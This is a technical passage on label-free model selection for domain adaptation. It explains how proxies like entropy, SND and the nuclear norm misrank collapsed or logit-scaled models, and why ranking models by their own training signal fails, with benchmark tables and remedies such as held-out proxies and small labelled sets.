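Suppose the candidates' accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the proxy equals accuracy plus an error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The model with the highest score probably has both above-average accuracy and a positive error.

To find how much of a high score reflects accuracy, divide the covariance of accuracy and proxy by the variance of the proxy. If the errors are unrelated to accuracy, the covariance is simply the variance of accuracy, 3² = 9. The variance of the proxy is 9 + 4² = 25, so the factor is

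9 / (9 + 16) = 0.36

A model whose proxy score is 10 points above average is therefore expected to be only 3.6 points more accurate than average. This assumes that the models' accuracies and the proxy's errors are independent and normally distributed, and that the errors have the same spread for every model.

The next table applies the same assumptions to pools of different sizes. The first three columns of results are in points above the pool's average.

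| Models in the pool | Highest proxy score | Accuracy of that model | Best accuracy in the pool | Selection regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 5.8 | 9.7 | 3.9 |

Here, the chosen model still gets better as the pool grows, but its proxy score rises faster than its accuracy, and the regret increases.

If the proxy is noisier for some models than for others, the model with the highest score may not have the largest expected lead. If the error is 2 points for one family and 8 for another, the factors are 0.69 and 0.12. A model from the first family that scores 3 points above average then has an expected lead of 2.1 points, while one from the second family that scores 10 points above average has an expected lead of only 1.2.

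Assuming normally distributed errors also ignores the worst case, in which a useless model gets a near-perfect score. Suppose 1% of models have collapsed, giving almost every input the same answer, and the proxy scores them above all others. Choosing the top-scoring model then gives worse results as the pool grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a collapsed model. The chance is about 10% for a pool of 10, 63% for a pool of 100, and almost 100% for a pool of 1,000.

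Soft neighbourhood density (SND), a proxy proposed by Saito, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Tune it the Right Way*, has this weakness. Let Sᵢⱼ be the similarity between a model's predicted probabilities for target inputs i and j. SND computes

Pᵢⱼ = exp(Sᵢⱼ/0.05) / (sum of exp(Sᵢₖ/0.05) over all other inputs k)

and averages the entropy of these shares over all inputs. A high value means that each input has many near-identical neighbours, as it should if the model groups each class tightly. But if 500 of 1,000 scans are sick, a perfect and fully confident model gives each scan 499 identical neighbours and scores ln 499 = 6.21. A model that calls every scan healthy scores ln 999 = 6.91.

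Saito and colleagues acknowledge that SND wrongly favours models that have collapsed in this way. It did well in their tests, where they used it to choose among checkpoints trained with four or five values of one setting. Across four training methods and four transfers between image collections, the chosen models had an average accuracy of 74.3%, close to the best possible 75.5%. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* instead drew 100 random combinations of settings per method, with learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.1, and many of the resulting checkpoints had probably collapsed. On 18 of its transfers, SND's average weighted rank correlation with accuracy was between −0.75 and −0.89, depending on the version.

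### Raising the score without changing a prediction

A classifier with logits of 2 and 0 has a confidence of 0.88. Doubling the logits to 4 and 0 raises its confidence to 0.98 and lowers its entropy from 0.37 to 0.09, but the predicted class stays the same. A developer who doubles all of a model's logits therefore moves the model up a ranking by confidence or entropy without making it more accurate.

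Scores that use only predicted classes, including source accuracy, agreement between models, LaF and neighbourhood invariance, are immune to this. A consensus of votes is also immune, but EnsV is not if it averages probabilities, because a model with larger logits then has more influence on the consensus.

With two classes, doubling the logits also leaves average thresholded confidence (ATC) unchanged, because its threshold moves with the confidences. With three or more classes, doubling the logits can change which scans have the highest confidence, so ATC can change too. For example, logits of (1.4, 0, −10) give a confidence of 0.80, and logits of (2, 0, 0) give 0.79. After doubling, the first confidence is 0.94 and the second is 0.96.

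Difference of confidences (DoC) has no such protection. If every source scan has logits of 2 and 0 and every target scan has logits of 1 and 0, confidence is 15 points lower on the target. Doubling the logits reduces this drop to 10 points, which raises the estimated accuracy by five points. The nuclear norm, confidence optimal transport, SoftmaxCorr and effective invariance also use probabilities, so scaling the logits can change them.

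A team with labelled source data can reduce the problem by applying temperature scaling to every model before computing the proxy. The team could also replace each model's probabilities with 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others, but that discards any useful information in the confidence.

### Training on the proxy

Test-time adaptation updates a trained model on unlabelled target data. *Tent* (2020) does this by minimising the entropy of the model's predictions. *Tent* warned that too much progress on a substitute task could harm the real one. It argued that its entropy objective needed no special limit, but later results contradict this. Minimising entropy raises the largest logit whether or not it belongs to the correct class, as *ZeroSiam* (2025) points out.

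In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) studied why entropy minimisation helps at first and then fails. The usual explanation was that it helps by reinforcing confident predictions, which tend to be right. To test this, they adapted a network to noisy photographs after removing the 45% that it already classified correctly. Accuracy on separate photographs still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 when they removed nothing.

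They then ran Tent for 50,000 steps on many sets of corrupted images and examined the network's features. The images formed tighter clusters in over 98% of cases, both while accuracy was rising and while it was falling. The clusters stayed near the average features of the training classes while accuracy rose, then drifted away as it fell. Larger drifts went with larger losses of accuracy (a correlation of −0.79). A proxy based on cluster tightness would therefore have kept improving after accuracy began to fall.

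A model's predicted class frequencies can give some warning of collapse. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), which studies medical images, reports that collapse is more likely when these frequencies are far from the true ones before adaptation. Common safeguards include penalising changes that would make the model forget its source training and skipping uncertain inputs, though skipping these still leaves the inputs that the model gets confidently wrong.

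Researchers also apply entropy minimisation to language models to make their answers more consistent. Another approach rewards a language model for giving the answer that most of its own attempts agree on. Suppose a model answers 70% of the questions correctly in 80% of attempts. On the other 30%, it gives the same wrong answer in 80% of attempts and the right answer in the rest, so its overall accuracy is 62%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 70% and its consistency to 100%. The same training would also make a second model perfectly consistent, even if its most common answer is right on only half the questions, so consistency could no longer distinguish the two.

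Consistency training for images has the same problem. For example, the loss used to train Talks and colleagues' mitochondria models rewards outlines that stay unchanged, whether or not they are correct.

The desired model may not minimise a training objective that includes an invariance penalty. In the earlier example of haze and a marker, training on source loss plus the IRM penalty favours the model that uses the marker, whatever the penalty's weight. Chen and colleagues prove that adding V-REx rules out the unwanted solutions in this family of examples.

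Optimising a signal can still be useful. SWAD improved accuracy by seeking flat solutions, although measured sharpness ranks models poorly. Press and colleagues used entropy minimisation to estimate accuracy. They adapted a model for 1,000 steps and counted how many predictions changed, giving more weight to predictions that had been confident. More changes implied lower accuracy. On 23 datasets, the estimates were off by 5.75 points on average, about 30% less than with confidence optimal transport. The method is promising for ranking because they used the same conversion from changes to accuracy for several architectures. However, they tested only estimation error.

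### Ranking models by the signal they trained on

Ericsson and colleagues' benchmark, described in the section on dataset distances, includes the clearest failures. It tested Tent and SHOT, another method for adapting a trained model. SHOT trains on information maximisation, which rewards predictions that are confident and spread over the classes. The table shows the accuracy of the model selected using each method's own training signal. The candidates always included the unadapted model.

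| Method and target data | Unadapted model | Chosen by the training signal | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent, corrupted CIFAR-10 | 70.6% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Tent, Office-Home | 57.0% | 2.4% | 57.2% |
| SHOT, corrupted CIFAR-10 | 70.6% | 46.8% | 86.2% |
| SHOT, Office-Home | 57.0% | 10.8% | 60.2% |

On Office-Home, which has 65 classes, selecting Tent models by entropy gave accuracy barely better than guessing. Entropy worked well on corrupted CIFAR-10, so results there would not have revealed this problem. Selecting with proxies that compare predicted classes with clusters of features gave 55.9% accuracy, probably because this picked the unadapted model in most cases. For SHOT on Office-Home, every proxy led to bad selections, so training on the signal a proxy measures can't be the only cause.

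Results for methods that train on source and target data together are less clear. The next table shows selection regret in points, calculated from Ericsson and colleagues' averages over 21 transfers. MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures the distance between source and target outputs.

| Proxy | Models trained on the same signal | Models from the other five adaptation methods | Models trained only on source data |
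|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | 4.2 | 5.8 | 10.7 |
| MMD | 20.8 | 17.8 | 1.9 |

MMD ranked models very accurately if they had never been adapted to the target, but very poorly otherwise. The nuclear norm was slightly more accurate on models trained to maximise it than on the rest.

*Three New Validators* tested the nuclear norm on more training methods. The table shows average weighted rank correlations over the same 18 transfers as the SND results. ClassAMI measures how well predicted classes match clusters of features.

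| Training method | Nuclear norm | ClassAMI | Source accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATDOC (learns from its own predicted labels) | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| MCD (two classifiers that disagree) | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| IM (information maximisation) | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| GVB (hides the domain from a classifier) | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| MCC (penalises confusion between classes) | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
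| BNM (maximises the nuclear norm) | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| BSP (another loss based on singular values) | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.87 |

The nuclear norm ranked ATDOC's models very well but ranked those of BNM, GVB and BSP poorly. Goodhart's law would suggest the poor result for BNM, which trains on the nuclear norm, but GVB and BSP don't train on it. Source accuracy was steadier on these transfers. On some DomainNet transfers, however, source accuracy ranked the unadapted model first, even though adaptation had improved target accuracy.

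Selecting by entropy can also work for models trained on a similar objective. In Saito and colleagues' tests without missing classes, it worked about as well as selecting by SND for two methods that group similar inputs or learn from confident predictions. When the target lacked some source classes, selecting by entropy gave an MCC model with 53.8% accuracy on one transfer, where the candidates ranged from 53.7% to 72.0%. For DANN, which makes source and target features hard to tell apart, selecting by entropy gave a model with 35.1% accuracy, while selecting by SND gave one with 70.8%. The DANN model selected by entropy had confidently matched target images to the wrong source classes.

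Training on a signal doesn't always make it useless for selection, but it makes it easier for a model to score well without high accuracy. Even when reusing a training signal for selection does no obvious harm, the evidence that it helps is weak. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, adding MMD to the selection rule usually gave a better model, but when the models had trained on MMD, it did so on only one of three datasets.

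### Held-out proxies, combined proxies and a few labels

One precaution is to rank models by a proxy that played no part in their training. For models trained on the nuclear norm, ClassAMI had a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.43 for the nuclear norm itself. The held-out proxy should also measure something different from the training objective. Information maximisation and the nuclear norm both reward confident, varied predictions, so neither provides an independent check on the other.

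Even then, the protection is incomplete. When ClassAMI was used to choose among models trained on the nuclear norm to read digits on coloured backgrounds, the top five training runs had an average accuracy of 24.8%, while the unadapted model reached 57.6%. Ericsson and colleagues recommend computing the proxy on target inputs that the models did not use for adaptation, which improved model selection with all the best proxies in their tests. A hospital could set aside part of its unlabelled archive for this without taking up radiologists' time.

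Combining proxies can average out their errors. In the example at the start of this section, averaging four proxies with independent errors would raise the factor from 0.36 to 9/(9 + 4) = 0.69. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.5, the factor would rise only to 0.47.

In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) combined 13 proxies on seven transfers between collections of brain scans or chest X-rays. They used each proxy to select one checkpoint from every training method. They then averaged the selected models' predictions to get provisional labels, and chose the checkpoint whose predictions matched those labels best.

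| Selection rule | Average accuracy of the chosen model |
|---|---|
| Best single proxy | 81.5% |
| Each proxy nominates one checkpoint from the whole pool | 81.7% |
| Average of all checkpoints, without nominations | 83.0% |
| Each proxy nominates one checkpoint per training method | 84.5% |
| Best checkpoint | 90.8% |

Xiong and colleagues' method cut the regret by just under a third, to 6.4 points. About half the improvement over the best single proxy came from averaging all the models, without using the proxies. Nominating models from the whole pool added little. Xiong and colleagues suggest that each proxy may then favour models trained on an objective like its own. The method remains vulnerable to mistakes that most of the nominated models share.

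A team can also use the models' combined predictions instead of choosing one model. In *Addressing Parameter Choice Issues in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Aggregation* (2023), simple combinations such as a majority vote beat two importance-weighted selection rules on at least five of seven datasets. The hospital would then have to run and maintain several models.

Labelled data from elsewhere can at least help remove collapsed models. In *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration for First-Shot Anomalous Sound Detection*, Mkrtchian (2026) chose among systems that detect faulty machines by their sound. The proxy measures how similarly a system scores normal sounds in two recording conditions, so a collapsed system that detects nothing can get a perfect result. Selecting by the proxy alone led to such a system in three of five tests. Removing the tenth of systems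 that did worst on labelled recordings of other machines prevented this every time.

Those labelled recordings were almost useless for ranking the remaining systems. In 2025, performance on them had a rank correlation of 0.06 with the final results, compared with 0.91 for the proxy. But the proxy had an advantage in only one of the three years that Mkrtchian tested. In the other two, a fixed default setting did as well or better.

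Labels from the target are a stronger check. *Gotta Adapt 'Em All* (2018) selected models with five labelled target images per class, and Saito and colleagues suggest a small labelled set when no label-free rule works well. CODA can choose which inputs to label.

A small labelled sample is noisy too. If a model is 80% accurate, its measured accuracy on 100 random scans has a standard error of 4 points, the same as the proxy's error in the opening example. Picking the best of 1,000 models on those scans would again favour lucky ones. But correct labels reveal a collapsed model's mistakes, and the hospital can halve the standard error by labelling 400 scans instead of 100. After choosing among shortlisted models this way, it should measure the winner's accuracy on labelled scans that weren't used to choose it.
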